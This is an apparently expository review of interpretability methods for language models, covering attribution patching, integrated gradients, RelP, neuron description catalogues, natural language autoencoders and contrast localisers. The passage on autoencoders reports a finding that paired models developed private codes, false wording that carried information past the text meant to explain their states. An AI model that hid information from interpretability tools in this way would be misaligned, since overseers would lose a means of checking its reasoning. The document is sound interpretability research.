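The estimate is called first-order because it uses the slope and ignores any curve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine the next term, which for a single neuron is ½(a′ − a)² × ∂²m/∂a². They found that the main error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and that the shape of the neuron's own activation function barely predicts this error. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was about 20 per cent of the range of true effects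 on two tasks, and 53 per cent on a test of factual recall.

Errors of this size can change a shortlist. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by patching but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A shortlist of the 20 highest attributions would have left it out.

Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons why attribution misses important units. One is saturation, where an attention weight is so close to 1 that a small change in its inputs hardly moves it, although the large change in a real patch would. The other is cancellation, where a unit pushes the output up directly and down through later layers. If the estimates of these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the total far too small.

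They recommend patching the units with the highest attributions to see which of them matter. This removes false positives but misses any important unit that scored too low to be tested. So they also patch random groups of low-scoring units, which puts a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. Someone using a catalogue could run the same check on the units they ruled out based on the descriptions.

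### When either of two units is enough

A small example shows why these methods can disagree completely. Suppose an output y depends on two units, a and b:

y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

Suppose units a and b both equal 1 and the output is min(1, a + b). Ablating either unit alone leaves the output at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. The gradient with respect to each unit is also 0, because a + b is well above the point where the output levels off. Single ablations and gradient-based attribution therefore both assign no effect to either unit, even though the two together account for the whole output.

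Integrated gradients was designed for functions that level off like this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it to measure how much each input to a network contributes. They pick a baseline, such as zero, and move gradually from the baseline to the actual input, averaging the gradient along the way:

score of a = (a − a₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂a dα

Here a₀ is the baseline value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. They prove that the scores of all the inputs add up to the total change in the output. One of their illustrations, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, is the same function as the one above with x in place of a + b. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.)

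If both units rise from 0 to 1 together, then a = b = α and y = min(1, 2α). The gradient with respect to a is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Both units therefore get a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the full output of 1. If a rises while b stays at 1, the output is always 1, so the gradient with respect to a is 0 and a gets a score of 0.

| Measurement | Score for a | Score for b |
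|---|---|---|
| Ablating one unit at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Activity times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, varying both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, varying one alone | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring one unit after ablating both | 1 | 1 |

All of these scores are correct. A score of 0.5 is a unit's share of the two units' joint effect, 0 is how much the output would lose without that unit, and 1 is how much the unit can produce by itself. However, someone who discards every unit that scores 0 would discard both causes of the output under three of the five measurements.

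The same choice arises inside a language model, because Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for a network's inputs and left open how to apply it to hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, vary the input and measure how much of the effect passes through each hidden unit, so all the units change together. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) varies internal activity directly, as if it were the input. If researchers do this for one unit at a time, a backup unit stays at full strength and hides the effect. This also takes a lot of computation, because each unit needs its own backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that scoring heads one by one, in ten steps each, takes about 25 days of GPU time per task for models of eight billion parameters or more.

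Real models contain interchangeable units, and some units take over when another is ablated. In a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence, Chen and colleagues found that interchangeable connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while connections that had to work together usually came from components with different functions. A searcher who has found one unit might therefore be able to use a catalogue to find others with similar descriptions and ablate them as a group. The evidence comes from only one task in a small model, but this use of descriptions doesn't require them to predict a unit's effect.

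### How RelP manages with one backward pass

Integrated gradients needs several backward passes because the gradient changes between the baseline and the input. In a linear function the gradient is the same everywhere, so one pass would be enough. RelP (relevance patching) uses this by making the model linear, or nearly linear, for the input under study. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time.

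They first run the real model and record its activity. When they calculate gradients, they treat some of the recorded quantities as constants. They fix the attention weights, so that each head takes a weighted sum with known weights. They also fix the number by which the model divides the residual stream when it rescales it. Finally, they write the SiLU function as u × σ(u), where σ(u) lies between 0 and 1, and fix σ(u) at its recorded value. This changes the gradients but not the model's outputs.

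One part is still not linear, because a neuron's activation in Llama is the product of two quantities that both depend on the residual stream. Multiplying each factor by its gradient counts the product twice. For 3 × 4, the gradient with respect to the 3 is 4 and with respect to the 4 is 3, so each factor scores 12 and the total is 24, twice the product. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such quantities. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the scores still add up correctly from layer to layer.

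A unit's score is then its change in activity times its gradient in this simplified model. If there is no matching input to compare with, researchers use the unit's whole activity instead.

We can apply the method to the example with two units by writing y as (a + b) × f, where f is whatever factor gives the right output, here ½. With f fixed, y = ½a + ½b, and each unit scores 0.5, as it did with integrated gradients when both units varied together. But the result depends on how we write the function. If we write y as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the ReLU is inactive, and fixing it in that state gives both units 0. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this objection to the older method from which RelP derives, because it could give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs.

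The case for RelP is therefore mostly empirical. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with patching on 100 sentences in which a model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects measured by patching, while ordinary attribution's had a correlation of 0.006, too low to be useful. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

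### The agreement experiment

Arora and colleagues used these methods to test the common belief that single neurons are too muddled to explain a behaviour and that researchers need SAE latents instead. They ran the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the four types of sentence in the agreement test.

For each type of unit, they scored every unit on the training pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness and completeness on the held-out pairs. They repeated this for circuits of different sizes to compare how many neurons and how many latents it took to reproduce the behaviour. The latents came from Llama Scope, a public collection. To keep the comparison fair to latents, the circuit could also include the part of the activity that they failed to reconstruct, if its score was high enough.

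An MLP block combines its neurons' activations into a list of numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of these output numbers. A likely reason is that the block applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to learn distinct roles during training, while each output number mixes all the neurons' activations.

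Arora and colleagues say that earlier studies mostly used the outputs, which may partly explain neurons' poor reputation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied agreement in the much smaller Pythia-70M and found that about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it.

The attribution method accounted for the remaining difference. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of latents. With RelP, they were about the same size, and around 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1 and a completeness close to 0. RelP also used one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neurons again did well with scores calculated without matching inputs. In two Gemma 2 models, neuron activations performed about as well as latents.

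This is good news for neuron catalogues, because the units they describe can be the right ones to look at. But Llama needs more than these 200 neurons to write "are". The comparison ablated only neurons, and the model also needs attention heads to carry the subject's number to the verb's position. The circuit could also omit neurons that raise the scores of both verb forms equally.

Yao and colleagues included an attention head in their much smaller circuit for Pythia-1B. They used RelP only to suggest neurons, added a few by hand to make 21 candidates, and dropped three whose removal made almost no difference. Ten of the remaining 18 neurons act at the subject and are especially active on plural nouns. The head carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb form. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the source of Arora and colleagues'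 sentences, had found a similar division among latents, with those in early layers detecting number and those in later layers promoting a verb form.

The circuit in Pythia-1B also worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia, where it was 73 per cent necessary and 82 per cent sufficient, but it failed on templates with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues do not claim the circuit is the whole mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

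They also followed the model through training. It learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of training steps and used mainly two heads for it. By the end of training, a different head had become the most important, although the model's accuracy had changed little. Measurements of a unit's effect can therefore go out of date if a developer trains the model further, even when the behaviour looks the same.

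### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Measuring a unit's effect accurately does not establish what the unit does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a machine that engineers understand completely. They applied neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. One method was to damage a part and see which behaviours fail.

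Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games.

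The chip's transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and no part of the chip is dedicated to any game. A transistor can be necessary for only one of three games because that game happens to depend on an operation that the other two can start without, and a fourth game might depend on it too. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a catalogue might label it.

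The comparison with language models is limited because engineers designed the chip in orderly modules, and it has much less redundancy than a network that learned its own solutions. But the same mistaken inference is just as easy to make about a neuron. If ablating a neuron makes Llama write "is" after "The parents", the neuron may handle plural subjects, or it may do something more general that this sentence happens to need.

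Jonas and Kording think their experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, for example by having the chip repeat one mathematical operation. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model by patching between "The parents" and "The parent", which rules out many of the general functions that an ablation would disturb.

The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing show why it is risky to discard units. The experiment showed only that the three games still start without any one of these transistors, when all the others are in place. Some may be needed later in a game, or for instructions that none of the three games uses while starting, so the result is no reason to exclude them from a search for the cause of any other behaviour.

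## Do the descriptions match what units do?

The description "terms related to reinforcement learning" could mean that such terms activate a neuron, that the neuron makes the model more likely to write them, or that it helps the model answer a particular question about the subject. These are claims about the neuron's input, effect and role, respectively. Finding the cause of a behaviour requires knowing the role, but most descriptions are based on texts that activate the neuron, so they support only a claim about its input.

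*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a unit that responds to one topic but makes the model write about another. The unit is most active on sentences about competition in business and finance, so "business competition" would describe its input accurately, but raising its activity makes the model write about war. Nobody could have predicted this effect from the description, although the link becomes clear in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

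The unit's role also depends on the prompt. Suppose a model has to continue "Profits this quarter have" with either "risen" or "fallen". The unit might be active because the text is about business, but if it makes only words related to war more likely, it has no direct influence on the choice. Searching a catalogue for "business" would find the unit even though it is irrelevant here. Someone who wanted to know why the model had brought up war would miss it, because its description mentions only business.

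### One neuron in several collections of text

Even claims about which inputs activate a unit can be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of passages from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

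On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In the novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these collections would have written a convincing description and had no reason to doubt it.

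To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets came from a neuron and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons but in only 14 per cent of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has its own function.

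Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies a largely separate region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be similar to each other, and which group of similar sentences is furthest along depends on the collection.

This result may not fully carry over to current catalogues. The "neurons" were the final list of 768 numbers that BERT produces for a sentence, which resemble entries in the residual stream more than the MLP activations that Transluce described. Arora and colleagues found that MLP activations are much better units for building small circuits than the numbers an MLP block outputs. Transluce also used both chat conversations and web pages, so its descriptions are less likely to fit only one kind of text, but confirming this would require scoring them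 separately on each kind.

### Testing the descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's catalogue more directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They chose 300 neurons at random from the best 0.6 per cent of the catalogue, the about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on those phrases. They also searched a large body of text for other phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the description.

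On average, 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted a neuron's description activated the neuron, and only 50 per cent of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. One neuron, described as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The 50 per cent figure may slightly understate how well the descriptions fit, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had written the descriptions to fit strong activations.

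Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not have fewer errors. Huang and colleagues explain why with an imaginary neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each description on ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Random texts hardly ever contain "2001", so wrongly including it in the description would almost never lower the score. Transluce's scoring has the same weakness, since it also uses only five random texts.

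Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions could locate neurons that affect the output. They explain the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons carries the year, patching in their activity from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The tasks they report include converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they patched neurons chosen by their descriptions, at random, or by how closely their activity followed the relevant words in the test inputs.

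On most tasks, choosing neurons by description worked about as well as choosing them at random. Only the descriptions related to numbers did better. Choosing neurons by their activity during the task worked far better than either method, so the relevant neurons could be found without the catalogue. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons chosen by activity accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. The researchers found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

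This is strong evidence against searching that particular catalogue, but its descriptions were poor by today's standards. More accurate descriptions of what a unit responds to may still not be enough, because a unit can respond very cleanly to something and have little effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found this in GPT-2 small, using prompts in which two people go somewhere, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder and identified fifteen latents that each responded strongly to one name.

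Ablation reduced the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73 for the correct name over the wrong one. With all fifteen latents ablated at once, the model still gave the correct name on 98 per cent of the prompts. Latents that responded more selectively to one name tended to have less effect (correlation −0.56), but this comes from a handful of latents in a small model, so the true relationship could be much weaker. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the latents still responded to their names, so their descriptions would have remained accurate about input, but the latents lost much of their effect.

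### What the strongest activations leave out

A neuron doesn't need to be very active to matter. Because attribution multiplies activation by gradient, a neuron with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5 scores as high as one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.05. If a neuron reaches 10 on medical texts and only 1 on geography questions, a catalogue would describe it as medical, even if its weaker activity helped decide the answer to a geography question.

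Choi and colleagues noticed this gap when some neurons with high attributions turned out to be only moderately active. The simulation score doesn't reveal it, because most of the scoring texts are again the ones that activate the neuron most, and the random texts often barely activate it. One remedy is to include texts from the middle of a neuron's activation range. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that earlier researchers had done this for some SAE latents.

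Most descriptions also assume that the words around the active token explain the activation. *ADAG* calls this "locality bias" and tests it on 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers ran the model on 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, and kept the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly in either direction. They then used gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the activation.

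The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the activation depended on tokens further back. Someone who reads a short excerpt around the active word could therefore describe the word correctly but miss what made the neuron respond to it. Transluce's web excerpts were only 65 tokens long, so they could not reveal dependence on anything further back than that.

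A neuron's effect can also appear later in the text. In a second test, the researchers identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct token, for every next-token prediction in 100 documents. In the lowest layer, this neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time. In higher layers, it was more often at the position of the prediction. A description of what an early-layer neuron adds at its own position could therefore miss much of what it does.

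### Describing the output as well

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit by its effects. In VocabProj, they multiply the unit's direction by the matrix that produces the logits to see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers most. In TokenChange, they raise the unit's activity on 32 random pieces of text and record which logits change most. A language model then turns the list of tokens into a description. Both methods require much less computation than searching a huge collection for texts that activate the unit.

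They compared these descriptions with ordinary ones for about 12,000 neurons and SAE latents in four models. To test whether a description matched the inputs that activate a unit, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. To test whether it matched the unit's effect on output, they raised the unit's activity while the model containing it continued prompts such as "I think". Another language model was given this text along with two sets produced by raising random units, and had to pick the set that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

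Each kind of description was better at what it was designed for. For Llama's neurons, Transluce's descriptions passed the input test 90 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for VocabProj and 74 per cent for TokenChange. The output-based methods did better on the effect test. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj's descriptions passed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary descriptions. Combining the sources usually improved results on both tests.

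The effects of MLP units were harder to describe. Even the best descriptions passed only 45 to 50 per cent of the time, not far above chance. Poor descriptions may not be the only reason, because a single MLP unit may change the text too little for anyone to recognise its effect. The test holds a unit at a high activation on every token, so a description that passes may not apply to the unit's normal activity.

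Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared both kinds of description for 100 latents in Gemma. The two were similar in 41 per cent of cases and had no clear relation in 13 per cent. In the rest, the description of the output was broader or covered a different aspect of the same latent. This sample probably overstates the agreement, because it included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

Output descriptions can also fill gaps in a catalogue. No text in the collection activates some latents, so they have no description of the usual kind for a searcher to find. The researchers wrote new prompts using the tokens that these latents raise or lower. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the latents they tried in Gemma's residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those in its MLP layers.

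*NeuronScope* addresses the separate problem of neurons that respond to several things. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 senses per neuron in the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B that it covers, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising the descriptions against real activations raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.10. In Llama's layer 20, for example, the average rose from 0.46 to 0.52. These gains are relative to the same system without the revision step, so they show that revising helps but don't test whether having several descriptions does.

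These counts seem to conflict with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have one main function, but the studies used different models and different rules for when two senses count as one. Having several descriptions of a neuron would still help someone looking for one of its less obvious senses. However, *NeuronScope* also starts from the texts that activate a neuron most, so it can miss senses that appear only at lower activations, and it does not describe the neuron's effects.

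*ADAG* comes closer to describing a unit's role. For the prompts under study, it estimates how much each earlier token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Language models then describe these patterns for groups of neurons. For eight groups involved in the Dallas question, the best of 20 automatic descriptions predicted the contributions to the output better than an expert's did, with an average score of 0.81 against 0.65. The two were about equal at predicting the contributions of earlier tokens. But researchers can make such descriptions only after choosing a behaviour, so a catalogue prepared in advance cannot contain them.

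### Identifying a state without explaining it

A newer kind of description covers the model's whole state at one token instead of a single unit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of language models to produce these descriptions. One model, the verbaliser, turns the residual stream at one layer into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, reconstructs the stream from that text. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the stream.

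Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurately reconstructing a model's state from a text description shows only that the description identifies the state. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the state. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed numbers. To find out whether the model is softening bad news, researchers would have to change the state and see what the model writes.

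Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B support this argument. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder whose training started from deliberately false statements about each text ended up reconstructing 68 per cent of the variation, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one, while 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible. Even the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible only 7.6 per cent of the time, down from 21 per cent before the reconstruction training began.

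The false statements nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the end of the text reached 67 per cent. The reconstructor could therefore identify the state from a small, accurate part of the description and make little use of the rest.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this claim by claim on an autoencoder for the same model. Replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present, a similar check detected it only 28 per cent of the time. In a small artificial setting where the truth was known, the autoencoder's two models also developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor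 relied on that wording much less.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that the texts can still reveal something about a state's effects. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the verbaliser's text mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the text to mention a mouse instead, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between the two states to the model's residual stream. When the added difference was strong enough, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, the model learned from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, although the user wanted an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text made the model choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not mention any number.

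Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the evidence came from steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the reward experiment does not settle whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. Their case against relying on the score is convincing, but it does not establish that claims about what a state does are usually false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured accuracy only for claims about the input text.

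The argument applies to neuron catalogues too, because the simulation score measures only how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, not whether it is right about what the neuron does. Šekrst and Geld suggest using separate fields for the part of a description that identifies a state and the part that explains it, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. A neuron catalogue could likewise list and score inputs and effects separately, so that a person asking why a model wrote "war" could search the effects.

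## Selecting units by comparing two kinds of input

Researchers can pick a function, such as language, and look for the units that respond most when a model uses it, without having to describe every unit. Neuroscientists locate functions in the human brain this way, with a procedure called a functional localiser. To find the language areas, they scan people reading ordinary sentences or lists of made-up words, and pick the areas that respond more to the sentences. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so a difference in response probably comes from meaning or grammar.

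AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did the same with language models in *The LLM Language Network*. Each comparison scores every unit for one function, so the resulting catalogue has a single broad category, such as "language". Each comparison takes a few hundred short texts, and nobody has to write descriptions.

### How the language localiser works

The researchers gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They counted each entry in the stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units in Llama 3.1 8B. These units differ from the MLP neurons that Choi and colleagues described. Because the stream is a running sum, ablating one entry can remove the contributions of many neurons and attention heads at once.

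For each unit they calculated Welch's t, which compares the difference between two averages with how much the values vary:

t = (x̄ₛ − x̄ₙ) / √(sₛ²/nₛ + sₙ²/nₙ)

Here x̄ₛ and x̄ₙ are the unit's average responses to sentences and non-words, sₛ and sₙ are the standard deviations, and nₛ and nₙ are the numbers of texts. Suppose a unit averages 2 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. With 240 texts of each kind, t is about 5.5, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. With ten of each, the same averages would give a t of only 1.1.

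The researchers ranked the units by t and kept the top 1 per cent, or 1,310 units in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the cut-off is a rank, the procedure would return 1,310 units even if none of them were related to language. The researchers therefore needed ablations to test whether the models depended on the selected units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the localiser to 18 models and ran the language ablations on ten of them. Ablating the top 1 per cent of units lowered the average score on three sets of language tests from 73.3 to 44.8, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it only to 70.9. One of the sets, BLiMP, has the model choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50. Llama 2 13B's score on it fell from 84.8 to 51.4. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the random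 units were ablated, but repeated the word "fool" when the selected units were.

Ablating much shorter lists also had an effect, but its size varied between models. Ablating the top 0.125 per cent of units, which is 46 units, lowered Gemma 2B's score from 69.7 to 45.4. In Llama 3.1 8B the same share is 163 units, and ablating them lowered its score by less than two points.

### Mixed results for reasoning and social tasks

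The same researchers borrowed two more localisers from neuroscience. For reasoning, they compared sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with sums using numbers up to 20. For social understanding, they compared ten stories in which a character has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds of story contain a false representation of the world, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to think about someone's mind.

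The localisers for reasoning and social units worked much less well. On a multiple-choice mathematics test where guessing would score 25, ablating the reasoning units lowered the average score of ten models from 37.5 to 34.3, and ablating random units lowered it to 35.7. The researchers saw signs of specialised reasoning units in three models and of specialised social units in four. In Phi-3.5 Mini, accuracy on questions about false beliefs fell from 51 to 18 per cent whether they ablated the social units or random ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, ablating the social units lowered accuracy from 82 to 77 per cent, and ablating random units lowered it to 47 per cent.

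A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more negative results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the selected units did not lower scores significantly more than ablating random units on any of the six tests. On all three social tests, ablating the units from the arithmetic localiser lowered scores more than ablating those from the social localiser.

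On one mathematics test, disabling the units with the lowest t harmed performance the most. A very low t means that a unit responded more to easy sums than to hard ones, so it may well take part in arithmetic. Jamaa and colleagues, however, regarded these units as the least involved in the task and found the result surprising.

The social results may have been poor because ten stories of each kind are too few. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built four social localisers, based on false beliefs, what speakers intend to communicate, economic games and moral responsibility, and had GPT-5 write 100 new texts for each condition. With this larger collection they found causal evidence for social units, though they call their overall evidence that models reuse such units across tasks suggestive. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence that models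 lack specialised social units.

### A localiser for each rule of grammar

Someone investigating a grammatical error would want a narrower label than "language". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran a separate localiser for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. Each phenomenon has 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, the researchers recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token. They kept the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to the grammatical sentences compared with the ungrammatical ones.

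The selections were stable. When the researchers split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and ran the localiser on each half, the two lists shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. To check that the localiser was not just picking unusually active units, the researchers used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them ungrammatical. The overlap fell to 1.03 per cent.

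The researchers selected units using half of the pairs, set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. Accuracy did not fall significantly more for phenomena with more stable lists of units, so a localiser can consistently select the same units even if the model doesn't depend on them much.

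The lists for different phenomena mostly shared few units, and no unit was on all 67 lists in any model, which is evidence against a general set of grammar units. Agreement was the main exception. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared three types: subject–verb agreement ("the parents are"), determiner–noun agreement ("these books") and agreement between a word like "herself" and the person it refers to. Lists for one type shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with lists for the other types, compared with 6 to 8 per cent with lists for other areas of grammar.

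Some of this overlap may have little to do with agreement. The researchers also replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, leaving the grammar intact, and looked for units that responded to the change. These units overlapped with the agreement lists by 13 per cent, not far below the overlap between different types of agreement. The label also transfers poorly to other languages. In Gemma, the English agreement lists shared about 10 per cent of their units with the Russian lists and 2 per cent with the Chinese.

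### Would another comparison pick the same units?

A catalogue entry should not depend on one set of test sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked this by running the localiser for subject–verb agreement on three collections other than BLiMP. The units it selected overlapped with the BLiMP units significantly more than chance, but less than the units selected from the two halves of the BLiMP data overlapped with each other for any single phenomenon. A unit's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part in agreement.

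The units on two lists may do similar work even if the lists have few units in common, so counting shared units can miss the similarity. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found circuits for five tasks that test the form of language, such as grammar, and five that need reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for the language tasks overlapped little with each other. But when the researchers ablated everything outside one of these circuits, the model did better on the other language tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks.

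### Is the damage confined to one function?

The drop in language scores shows that models need the selected units, but the units could be doing something that every task requires. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it fails any task set in words. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the units' role in language from any role in reasoning.

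Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the opposite. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example of some patients who can speak but not sing and others who can sing but not speak. The first group alone would be weak evidence, because singing may be harder and suffer first from any damage, but the second group rules out that explanation. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) bases its distinction between language and reasoning partly on studies of people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke.

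The best evidence of this kind in language models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), who studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of the MLP neurons that supported the right answer, then patched those neurons while the model did a different task. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

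| Domain | Its own tasks, after changing its own neurons | Other domains' tasks, after changing its neurons | Its own tasks, after changing other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Changing the language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and had almost no effect elsewhere, while changing the formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.0 points and had little effect outside them. The differences for social reasoning were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

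Han and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution instead of using a localiser, so a neuron had to affect the answer as well as respond to the input. Their results show that large models can keep language and reasoning fairly separate, even though localisers for reasoning mostly failed to find specialised units. The ranking method may not be the only reason for this difference, because their models were also larger and their units were MLP neurons instead of entries in the residual stream.

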